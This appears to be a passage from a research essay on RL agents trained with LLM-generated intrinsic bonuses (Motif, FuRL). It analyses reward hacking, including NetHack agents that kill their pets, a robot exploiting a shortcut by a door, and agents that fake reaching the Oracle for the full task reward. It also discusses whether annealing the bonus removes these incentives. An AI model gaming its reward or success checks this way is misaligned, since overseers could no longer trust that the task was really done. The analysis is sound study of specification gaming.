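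The game score discourages agents from sparing their pets. Motif's agents trained only on the bonus killed their pets in about a third of games. If an experimenter replaced their bonus with the score, they would already be killing pets often enough for PPO to reinforce the behavior, and the rate would probably rise. An agent that killed its pet once in 10,000 games might continue to spare it for much longer, because PPO would rarely have a killing to reinforce.

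But agents trained with the bonus live longer, so a pet's help might earn them more points than killing it does. The score alone would then give them a reason to keep the pet alive. Continuing to train Motif's agents on only the score, and counting the pets they kill during that training, would settle the question. Training a second group with the bonus for the same number of extra steps would show how much of the change comes from longer training.

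If a shortcut's reward comes from the bonus, as with the robot beside the door, annealing the bonus removes the incentive to take it. The robot may still need a way to explore before it finds anything better. In FuRL, a second agent provides this by taking turns controlling the robot.

Fading out the bonus cannot remove a shortcut that earns the task reward. An agent that has learned to hallucinate the Oracle will still receive the full task reward of 500 after the bonus is gone. Alternatives become less attractive, because the agent no longer receives bonuses for new messages as it travels through new levels.

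Fading the bonus early could prevent the trick only by leaving the agent too weak to survive on the first level, and then it would not reach the real Oracle either. If the bonus ends after the agent has learned to fight but before it has found any Oracle, the task reward alone will reinforce whichever one it finds first. An agent that already travels to the real Oracle would probably continue to do so, since that route still earns as much reward as before. The two routes earn different rewards only if the success check changes, as in the version that requires a sober agent.
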